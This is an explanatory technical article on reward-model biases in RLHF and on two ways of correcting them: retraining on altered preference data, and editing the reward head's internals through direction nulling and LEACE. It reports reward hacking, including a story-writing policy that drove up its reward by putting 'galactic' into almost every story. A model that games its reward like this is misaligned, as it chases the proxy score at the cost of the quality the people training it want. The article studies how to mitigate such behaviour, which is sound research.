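# Editing Reward Model Internals Instead of Relabeling Preference Data

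## Reward models, their biases and the places where they can be corrected

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. To train a chatbot, developers collect human judgments on pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being adjusted is called the policy.

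Reward model scores only approximate what people want. Reward models tend to score responses higher for length, neat formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user, sometimes enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. An engineer who finds such a bias can change the preference data and retrain the reward model, or leave the data alone and edit the trained network, for example by removing the part of its internal state that tracks length. Editing takes less work, but it is less clear whether it improves the policy's behavior as much, because a reward model that passes its own tests can still train a bad policy.

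Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers have largely moved from preference-based reward models to verifiable rewards, such as answer checks and unit tests, for mathematics and code. Preference-based models are still valuable for counseling, creative writing and other open-ended work, where results are harder to check.

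### From pairs of answers to a score

Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 percent. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*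 (2025).

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The loss also has no term for quality itself, and anything that separates chosen from rejected responses lowers it. If annotators mostly picked the longer or more flattering answer, the network learns to reward length and flattery along with everything else that predicts their choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, count this as irreducible error, since more data of the same kind carries the same correlation.

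Developers commonly build the reward model out of a language model that already follows instructions. They take off its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put a reward head in its place. The head is a single linear layer. It takes the network's hidden state at the last token, a vector h that often has a few thousand entries, and computes

r = w·h + b,

where w is a weight vector of the same length and b is a constant. Between two responses b cancels, which leaves r(A) − r(B) = w·(h(A) − h(B)). However the earlier layers compute it, a preference for long answers has to arrive at the head as a difference between hidden states that points partly along w. That makes the head an obvious place to look for a bias and to cut it out.

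### From a score to a policy

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights. The policy generates N responses to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

A reward model can also label preference pairs in place of human annotators. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs without consulting a reward model during training. It widens the gap between the probability of the preferred response and that of the rejected one, each measured relative to the starting model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used a reward model to score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then marked the highest-scoring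 response as preferred and the lowest as rejected. Any bias in the scores carries over into labels made this way.

Reinforcement learning uses the numerical score directly. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets the expected score from an additional network trained to predict the reward, and clips the updates so that a single step gains little by moving the policy far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use this network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Baldo and colleagues, and compares each score with the group's average.

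Both methods normally come with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y that the policy π itself writes to a prompt x. Training then maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

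with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the old one, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Lambert derives it by rearranging the objective into −β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the maximum lies exactly there. PPO and GRPO reach this optimum only approximately, but it shows where they are heading.

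The optimal policy multiplies the odds of response A against response B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), so it depends on how far apart the two rewards are as well as which is higher. As Lamparth and colleagues observe, two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. Best-of-N and the DPO labeling described above use only the order of the scores. A correction to a reward model that flips no rankings on a test set would therefore not change the results of either method on the same responses, but it could still change what a policy learns by reinforcement.

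### The biases

Length bias is a difference in score caused by a response's length rather than by what the extra text contributes. The familiar form favors long responses, but a model can also favor short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then measured how often five reward models scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. An older model built on the DeBERTa network did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse, and in some cases preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one, because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and overcorrected.

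Format bias is a preference for surface features such as bold type, lists, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Overconfidence bias means that the reward model scores an assertive answer above a hedged one whether or not the assertive answer is true. According to Fein and colleagues, a sound model that is capable at the task should rank a correct direct answer first, then a correct hedged answer, then a wrong hedged answer, and a wrong direct answer last. All five of their models instead preferred wrong answers without the hedge, and accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. Sycophancy is a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. Unlike the other three biases, nobody can detect it from the response alone, because a reply such as "Yes, you are right" is sycophantic only if the user was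 wrong.

Shinoda and colleagues give an example of two responses to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and attributes the red and purple to a nonexistent "autumn hormone". The other explains in a few plain sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 versus −3.0468.

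Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that tiny gap corresponds to a 50.4 percent chance that an annotator would prefer the false answer. Best-of-N picks the higher-scoring answer however small the margin, so it returns the false answer every time the choice is between these two. At a β of 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used with a different reward model, the regularized optimum would multiply the odds in favor of the false answer by about 2.2.

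### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reward models, this means a score can track quality well on ordinary responses but fail on the unusual ones that the policy learns to produce during optimization.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that can give three answers. Two have probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and quality 0.4, but a spurious component of the reward gives it the highest score. Before training, the reward looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad one is rare. Under the exponential formula, the bad answer becomes more probable than the best one once its reward is higher by more than about 3.2β, since ln(0.49/0.02) ≈ 3.2.

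The pre-2025 studies measured this with artificial judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimized policies against a proxy reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result as a gold score that first rises with KL divergence from the starting policy and then declines. The KL penalty gave little protection. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

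Current models behave the same way. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write stories, with a preference reward model as its only signal. The reward rose steadily through 200 steps, but the policy's score on an outside creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. No list of known reward-model biases includes a bias toward "galactic", and such lists cover only the biases someone thought to look for.

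### Where a correction can go

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides the remedies into richer reward signals, limits on how hard or how far the policy optimizes, and evaluators that change along with the policy. For comparing retraining with editing, it is more useful to group the remedies by which of four things they correct: the preference data, the training objective or architecture, the internals of the trained model, or the finished score.

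A data-side fix changes the preference pairs before training. Strict relabeling, the narrowest form, only swaps the "preferred" mark between two existing responses, so the pair's loss changes from −log sigmoid(d) to −log sigmoid(−d), where d is the difference in score. Filtering deletes the pair's term from the loss, reweighting multiplies it by some factor, and constructed pairs add new terms. Relabeling cannot supply a comparison that the dataset lacks. If no pair compares a plain correct answer with a polished false one, swapping labels will not teach the reward model which to prefer. Success with constructed pairs is therefore not evidence that relabeling works.

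All data-side fixes need a preference dataset, a way to tell which labels or pairs are at fault, and a new training run. If the fix uses constructed pairs, a person, or more often another language model, must also write or select them. Baldo and colleagues, for example, added roughly 15,000 pairs to an original 30,000 when they tried to train known exploits out of a reward model.

Changing the objective or the architecture also requires retraining, but the labels can stay as they are. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and add a term to the Bradley–Terry loss that penalizes differences in score distribution between bins. They also describe an earlier design, ODIN, which gives the reward model two linear heads to separate content quality from length and uses only the quality head to train the policy. Besides computation, these methods need a measurement of the unwanted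 attribute, which is harder to automate for flattery than for length. The penalty on differences between bins also works against a legitimate signal when longer answers really are better on average.

An internal edit changes neither the data nor the training. Fein and colleagues subtract a direction from the hidden state just before the reward head. Shinoda and colleagues overwrite the activations of selected neurons, fewer than 2 percent of the total. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weight vector w. These edits require a set of examples from which to locate the bias and access to the model's weights or activations, which a service that returns only a score does not give. The bias must also be separable inside the network from the things worth rewarding. Liu and colleagues add that editing methods have usually required the engineer to name the bias in advance,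 which does not help with a bias nobody anticipated, such as "galactic".

An output-level correction adjusts the reward model's score after the model produces it, and needs only that score and some measure of the fault. The standard example is a length penalty. The version that Shinoda and colleagues use for comparison subtracts 0.001 points for each character of a response, so a difference of 16 characters is enough to reverse the result in the autumn leaves example. A correct answer also loses a full point for every 1,000 characters of necessary explanation. Baldo and colleagues use a more targeted version, in which one language model monitors training for suspicious habits and another deducts half a point for each habit it finds in a response. Penalizing one habit can also push the policy into another, as Lamparth and colleagues found when a per-token penalty made a policy's answers shorter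 but overconfident.

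## Retraining experiments: what changing the preference data achieves

A data-side fix tries to make an unwanted attribute useless for predicting which response won. Suppose that the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by

d = q + c·Δa,

where q is the part that comes from quality, Δa is how much more of the attribute the chosen response has (extra length, for instance), and c is the weight that the reward model puts on the attribute. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair pushes c by an amount proportional to

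sigmoid(−d) · Δa.

The first factor is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs it already predicts correctly and confidently have little effect. Training raises c as long as the longer response wins on balance among the pairs that quality doesn't yet explain.

Filtering, reweighting, relabeling and constructed pairs work by changing this balance. Constructed pairs can also be ties, for which the loss is −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d) and is lowest at d = 0. If the two responses are equally good and differ only in length, q is zero and the loss moves c toward zero, whether c is positive or negative.

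None of the main experiments tests strict relabeling, since they all delete pairs or construct new ones.

### Length balancing and filtering

Length balancing changes the preference data so that the longer response is chosen exactly as often as the shorter one. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, then made the distribution symmetric. For example, if the chosen response is 41 to 50 tokens longer in 600 pairs and 41 to 50 tokens shorter in 400, dropping 200 of the 600 would balance the two bins.

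The reward models were trained from Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Balancing the data changed the rank correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.11, but lowered accuracy at predicting the annotators' choices from 62.2 to 59.1 percent. The failure rate fell from 64 to 37 percent where annotators had chosen the shorter answer, and rose from 19 to 44 percent where they had chosen the longer one. Accuracy fell more on technical questions from Stack Exchange, from 60.7 to 54.2 percent, and barely fell on multi-turn dialogues.

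Bu and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between prompts. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. The right value of c therefore depends on the prompt, but balancing pushes it toward zero for every prompt. Longer answers also often contain more content, so a reward model that learns to ignore length may become worse at recognizing thoroughness. Their alternative keeps a separate length score and multiplies it by a weight that the network computes from the prompt. This raised accuracy on WebGPT to 63.2 percent with almost no correlation between score and length, although with two other base models accuracy stayed slightly below that of the ordinary reward model.

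The failure rates need careful interpretation, however, because Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" when the longer response won, without checking whether the prompt called for a long answer. Some of those wins presumably reflect the annotator bias that balancing is supposed to remove, so a reward model that stops copying the bias will look less accurate on test labels that still contain it.

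Filtering out faulty pairs sharply reduced a reward model's format bias in an experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and mixed in false pairs in which a response won only because it was in bold type or formatted as a list. The false pairs made up about 2 percent of the data, but the resulting reward model preferred bold text 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent of the time. Training without the format-biased examples brought both figures back to about 50 percent.

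Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank a better response above a worse one, fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across all four categories. Li and colleagues conclude that simply removing biased samples damages the reward signal. This is a bit strange if the deleted pairs compared identical text, since they would have held no information about quality. Perhaps favoring formatting improves scores on RewardBench. Filtering was also unusually easy here because the experimenters knew which pairs they had planted, whereas in ordinary data someone would have to find the 2 percent.

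### Pairing responses across prompts

The robust reward model method in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require finding the bad pairs or naming the bias. It relies on the fact that a response keeps its length and formatting when placed under a different prompt but loses its relevance.

For each prompt, the method takes the two original responses and adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other, randomly drawn examples. This gives two on-topic responses and four off-topic ones, and 14 new pairs:

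- In eight pairs, an on-topic response faces an off-topic one, and the on-topic response wins.
- In six pairs, both responses are off-topic, and the label is a tie.

Suppose that annotators tended to choose answers with bold text. In the eight pairs with a winner, bold text from other examples now loses to plain text that addresses the question. Winners and losers come from the same pool of responses, so on average they contain equal amounts of bold text. In the ties, the two responses differ in little except such artifacts, and the training loss pushes their scores closer together.

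The method assumes that even the rejected on-topic response is a better answer than a random text, which is usually true. It also misses artifacts that depend on the prompt, such as sycophancy, because "Yes, you are right" is merely irrelevant under an unrelated prompt.

Liu and colleagues started with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9b-it and 700,000 preference pairs. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful for training, so they scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original pairs gave 2.4 million. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons (51.5 to 65.6) and safety (78.5 to 83.9), while reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and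 code, where developers can use other rewards anyway.

Their model takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, whereas a reward model in the usual sense scores one response at a time. The method also improved ordinary single-score reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, where it raised the RewardBench average from 79.1 to 83.5 percent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing responses across prompts is effective.

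### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Cross-prompt pairs mostly teach the reward model to favor relevant responses. A more precise method is to have a language model change a single property of a response. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair.

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, creates preference pairs by changing an answer's quality. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version is labeled as preferred. For surface attributes, the method places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, much as RRM does. This doesn't require listing the surface biases in advance, which matters for unforeseen ones such as the "galactic" habit.

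The Crome experiments used UltraFeedback and three base models to compare Crome with an ordinary reward model and RRM. For single-score models on Gemma-2-9B, the RewardBench average was 79.1 percent with ordinary training, 83.5 with RRM and 85.5 with Crome. Much of the improvement came from safety, where the score rose from 69.3 to 84.1. On difficult chat comparisons, RRM scored higher than Crome, at 69.2 percent to 65.8. The pairwise version of Crome also did better than the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, none of which it had trained on.

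The gains depend partly on the model that does the rewriting. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise version's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

There is also a theoretical argument for why the method needs no list of biases. With k quality attributes, ℓ surface attributes and m rewritten pairs, the part of the error that depends on surface attributes grows only like √(log(k + ℓ)/m), so thousands of unknown surface attributes would do little harm. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that improving quality doesn't change the surface attributes. Length violates the second assumption, because adding a missing fact makes an answer longer. In practice, the ties have to make up for this, and the method did worse without them.

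Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, target five biases one by one: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they selected pairs from the Skywork preference dataset in which neither response showed it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the bias, and the original chosen response remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned four existing reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, sometimes with 250 ordinary examples added.

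The evaluation used 100 pairs per bias, with three human judgments on each. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs before the fix and 32.5 percent after it. The average gap between how often the models and the people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores barely changed.

The average hides large differences between the biases:

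| Bias | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the models had not preferred those features more than people did. The design makes this likely because the attribute appears only in losing responses, so training lowers c even where it was already right. The losing response was also the worse one before the rewrite, so these pairs don't isolate the attribute the way a comparison between two versions of the same answer would.

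Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, isolate length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer response was preferred, from a collection of 699,000, and used GPT-4o-mini to write versions that changed the length but kept the meaning, and others that worsened the content but kept the length. They counted a pair as biased if a reference reward model's ranking reversed in more than half of the comparisons where only length had changed, which happened for 47 percent of pairs. The reversed rankings became new training labels, and together with the rewrites that worsened the content, they made 412,286 training examples.

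The experiment fine-tuned a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small older model. On human comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. Its RewardBench average rose from 48.6 to 50.6 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent on either test. The fix seems to have removed a strong preference for long answers without teaching the model to recognize good ones. The claim of "no loss of overall accuracy" is a weak assurance because the model's overall accuracy was near chance to begin with. The new labels also came from reversing a reward model's verdicts, so the next model is trained on any mistakes the first one made.

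### Policies trained with the new reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, and Srivastava and colleagues used only best-of-N selection. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 as a judge preferred Crome's selection in 45 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22 percent, with the rest ties. The margin grew with N, which is encouraging because a larger N increases the chance that a flawed reward model will select an odd response.

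The policy results for RRM and for Kim and colleagues come from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long. The table gives each figure before and after the data-side fix. Only the changes are comparable between the two papers, because RRM uses GPT-4 as the opponent and Kim and colleagues use Llama-2-7B-chat.

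| Study and policy | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, best-of-64 | 2,992 → 1,770 | 57.6 → 63.0 | 40.5 → 62.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, DPO | 2,416 → 1,723 | 41.1 → 43.3 | 33.5 → 52.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO | 2,048 → 1,118 | 28.5 → 32.6 | 19.0 → 37.2 |

The length-controlled win rates rise by 18 to 22 points, but the plain win rates rise by only 2 to 5. Most of the benefit is that the policies do about as well or slightly better with much shorter answers. This is still an improvement, and brevity alone doesn't produce it. Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with their own version of the two-headed ODIN design, and it won only 11 percent of comparisons with even shorter answers, averaging 1,026. Their counterfactual reward model must therefore have carried some useful information about the policy's answers, even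 though its accuracy on RewardBench was at chance level.

Length balancing did worse. In the PPO experiments of Bu and colleagues, the starting model wrote 198 tokens on average, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 261, and the policy trained with the balanced one only 125. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy in 25 percent of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45 percent. The balanced reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length on a test set (−0.11), but reinforcement learning may have exploited even this slight preference for short answers. Some of the balanced policy's losses may also be due to a GPT-4o bias toward longer text, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators, including GPT-4o, departed from human judgment especially on length and vagueness.

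### The case for and against changing the data

The best argument for retraining is that it can change the score in ways no simple correction can. Detail might help up to a few hundred words and then become tiresome, or help in a tutorial and annoy in a factual lookup. A fixed penalty per token can't capture this, but retraining can if the data includes both pairs where detail helps and pairs where it hurts. Retraining also lets every layer adjust. Kim and colleagues tried the same data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had won stayed at 24.8 percent, while full fine-tuning roughly doubled it. LoRA doesn't always fail, though, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to reduce some biases.

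Another advantage of preference pairs is that people can read them. A reviewer can go through 1,000 examples, see exactly what the developer counted as better, and object. Objecting to a vector with several thousand entries is much harder. This advantage shrinks as the dataset grows, since nobody will read 412,286 examples. Developers can also reuse the dataset with a new base model, whereas an edit made inside one network has no obvious counterpart in the next.

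However, these methods require more data processing. RRM more than tripled its training set, although it reused existing text. Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs from 50,000 originals, and Crome requires several language-model calls for every original pair.

Rewrites are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues consider it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50, because some content has to be cut. Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites with a classifier and discarded only about 1 percent, which could mean that the rewrites were excellent or that the classifier accepted poor ones.

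A rewriting model can also leave artifacts. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite only the losing response in each training pair, so any phrasing habit it introduces becomes a sign of a bad answer. The same is true of the pairs in which Kim and colleagues degraded the content. Crome is less exposed to this problem because it uses improved rewrites as winning responses and degraded rewrites as losing ones.

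Objective-side methods change the loss instead of rewriting the data. The method of Li and colleagues, called DIR, trains a small classifier to predict from the reward model's hidden states whether the chosen response was the longer one, and penalizes the reward model when the classifier succeeds. Unlike a penalty on linear correlation, this can also catch nonlinear relationships. The chosen responses in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, but ordinary training still produced a correlation of 0.53 between score and length on a separate benchmark, so the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses are a poor guide to what a reward model will learn. DIR lowered the correlation only to 0.47. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with it nevertheless averaged 66.2 percent on nine capability tests, compared with 63.3 percent for one trained with a public reward model.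 *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), by contrast, reports rewards on mathematics that barely vary across length bins. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, train the reward only on latent variables that are independent of the bias. They regard both augmentation and regularization as often effective but ad hoc, without formal guarantees, though their own guarantee depends on assumptions about how the text is generated.

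With either approach, each new bias requires retraining the reward model, checking that nothing else broke, and training the policy again. Some of this work can be shared across biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, and a single fine-tuning run reduced all three biases while lowering the RewardBench score by about 0.9 percent. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mixes debiasing pairs with an equal amount of general preference data to protect the model's other abilities, which doubles the data used in each repair.

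## Experiments that remove a direction at the reward head

Subtracting the direction for a bias from the hidden state at the reward head takes only a few hundred example responses and some arithmetic. Fein and colleagues tried it on five reward models, for biases involving length, hedging, stated confidence and the position of an answer in a list.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues found a direction for response length by running each reward model on verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and recording the hidden state h at the last token. They subtracted the average state of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and rescaled the result to a unit vector p, called the difference-of-means direction. The dot product p·h measures how far a response's hidden state lies in the verbose direction.

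Nulling the direction replaces h by

h' = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1 nothing is left along p. The head then computes

w·h' = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

Because the reward head is linear, editing the hidden state of every response gives the same scores as replacing the head's weights w once with w − α(w·p)p, where p is the unit vector being removed and α sets how much of it is removed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equivalence for classifiers. An engineer can save the new weights and run the result as an ordinary reward model with no extra computation. The equivalence holds only at the last layer. After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the changed state nonlinearly, so no change to w reproduces the effect.

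The size and sign of the correction depend on w·p, which is how much the reward increases with movement along p. If w·p is positive, the edit lowers verbose answers relative to concise ones, and if it is negative, the edit raises them. The same edit can therefore correct a bias for or against length without the engineer knowing which the model has. But the correction per unit of p·h is the same for every prompt, so nulling resembles a per-token penalty that uses the network's internal measure of length instead of a token count.

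To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first made the bias directions perpendicular to each other so that the edit wouldn't subtract a shared component twice.

### An example with two axes

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, quality and length, and the head is w = (1, 0.5). A correct short answer at (2, 0) scores 2, and a wrong long answer at (1, 3) scores 2.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Nulling the length direction (0, 1) changes the head to (1, 0). The scores become 2 and 1, so the correct answer ranks higher.

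In practice the engineer has to estimate the direction from examples. If the long examples happen to be 3 units better and 4 units longer than the short ones, the difference of means is (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the edited head is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The edit removes more than half of the reward for quality and turns the reward for length into a penalty.

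| Answer (quality, length) | Original head (1, 0.5) | After nulling (0, 1) | After nulling (0.6, 0.8) | Same direction, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, long (1, 3) | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correct, long (2, 3) | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Wrong, short (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Removing the contaminated direction overcorrects, so that the correct long answer scores below the wrong short one, a pair that the original head ranked correctly. The edit would still pass a test that contained only the first two answers, because it puts those two in the right order.

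A weaker edit along the same contaminated direction scores both correct answers above both wrong ones. This holds for any α between about 0.28 and 0.83. At α = 0.5, for example, the head is (0.7, 0.1).

Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" more strictly. They apply it to a correction only if the optimized policy then has lower true quality and has not shifted toward another spurious feature. A table of scores cannot establish overcorrection in this sense, because it depends on what the policy writes after optimization.

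### What linear erasure guarantees

The theory behind nulling comes from concept erasure, which researchers developed mainly to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. The same mathematics applies to any linear head.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden states, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class. They tested it on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent.

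Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced INLP's loop with one projection along the difference between class means, the same operation as nulling at α = 1. This achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. They caution that a few outliers can shift a class mean, and with it the direction, away from where most of the data lie.

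*LEACE* (2023) proves why one projection is enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness, exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class's mean state, and for any convex loss, replacing each example's score with its class average never raises the expected loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score, so the original classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

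For a reward model, guardedness means that the verbose and concise examples receive the same average score whatever the head's weights are. A nonlinear network might still recover length from the edited states, but the reward head is linear, so this matters less here than in privacy applications.

The theorem leaves open how much to subtract from each individual response. Let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Nulling measures the amount by p·h. The LEACE edit adjusts this measurement for correlations between the entries of the hidden state:

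h' = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (d·Σ⁻¹d)] d.

Among all edits that multiply h by a matrix, add a constant, and satisfy the guarantee, LEACE changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. The proof also holds for distance measured along w alone, so LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the reward scores too.

The choice of erasure method can greatly affect how much a model's predictions suffer. One experiment in the LEACE paper erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no visible effect.

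But LEACE would not have fixed the two-axis example. The guarantee requires the edited head to be perpendicular to d, and in two dimensions every such head is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), including (0.4, −0.3). The problem was the examples used to estimate the direction.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this problem. Put in terms of length and correctness, the argument runs as follows. Suppose an edit removed length perfectly among correct answers and among wrong ones, so that correct answers have mean state m₁ and wrong answers m₀ regardless of length. Let β be the share of long answers that are correct minus the share of short answers that are correct. The mean states of long and short answers then differ by

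β(m₁ − m₀).

Erasing length across the whole dataset requires this to be zero. If long answers are correct more often, β is positive, so m₁ must equal m₀, and the average score no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. Erasing length overall must either remove that distinction or leave scores that differ by length among equally correct answers.

He and colleagues found the second outcome in chest X-rays, where tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE erased the tube from the image representations, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, which equalizes the means separately within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. The equivalent for a reward model is to compare long and short answers of equal quality.

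An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute correlates with the label. They classified tweets as happy or sad and used INLP to remove information about the author's dialect. When both dialects were equally common in both classes, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones came from one dialect, it fell from 84 to 67 percent.

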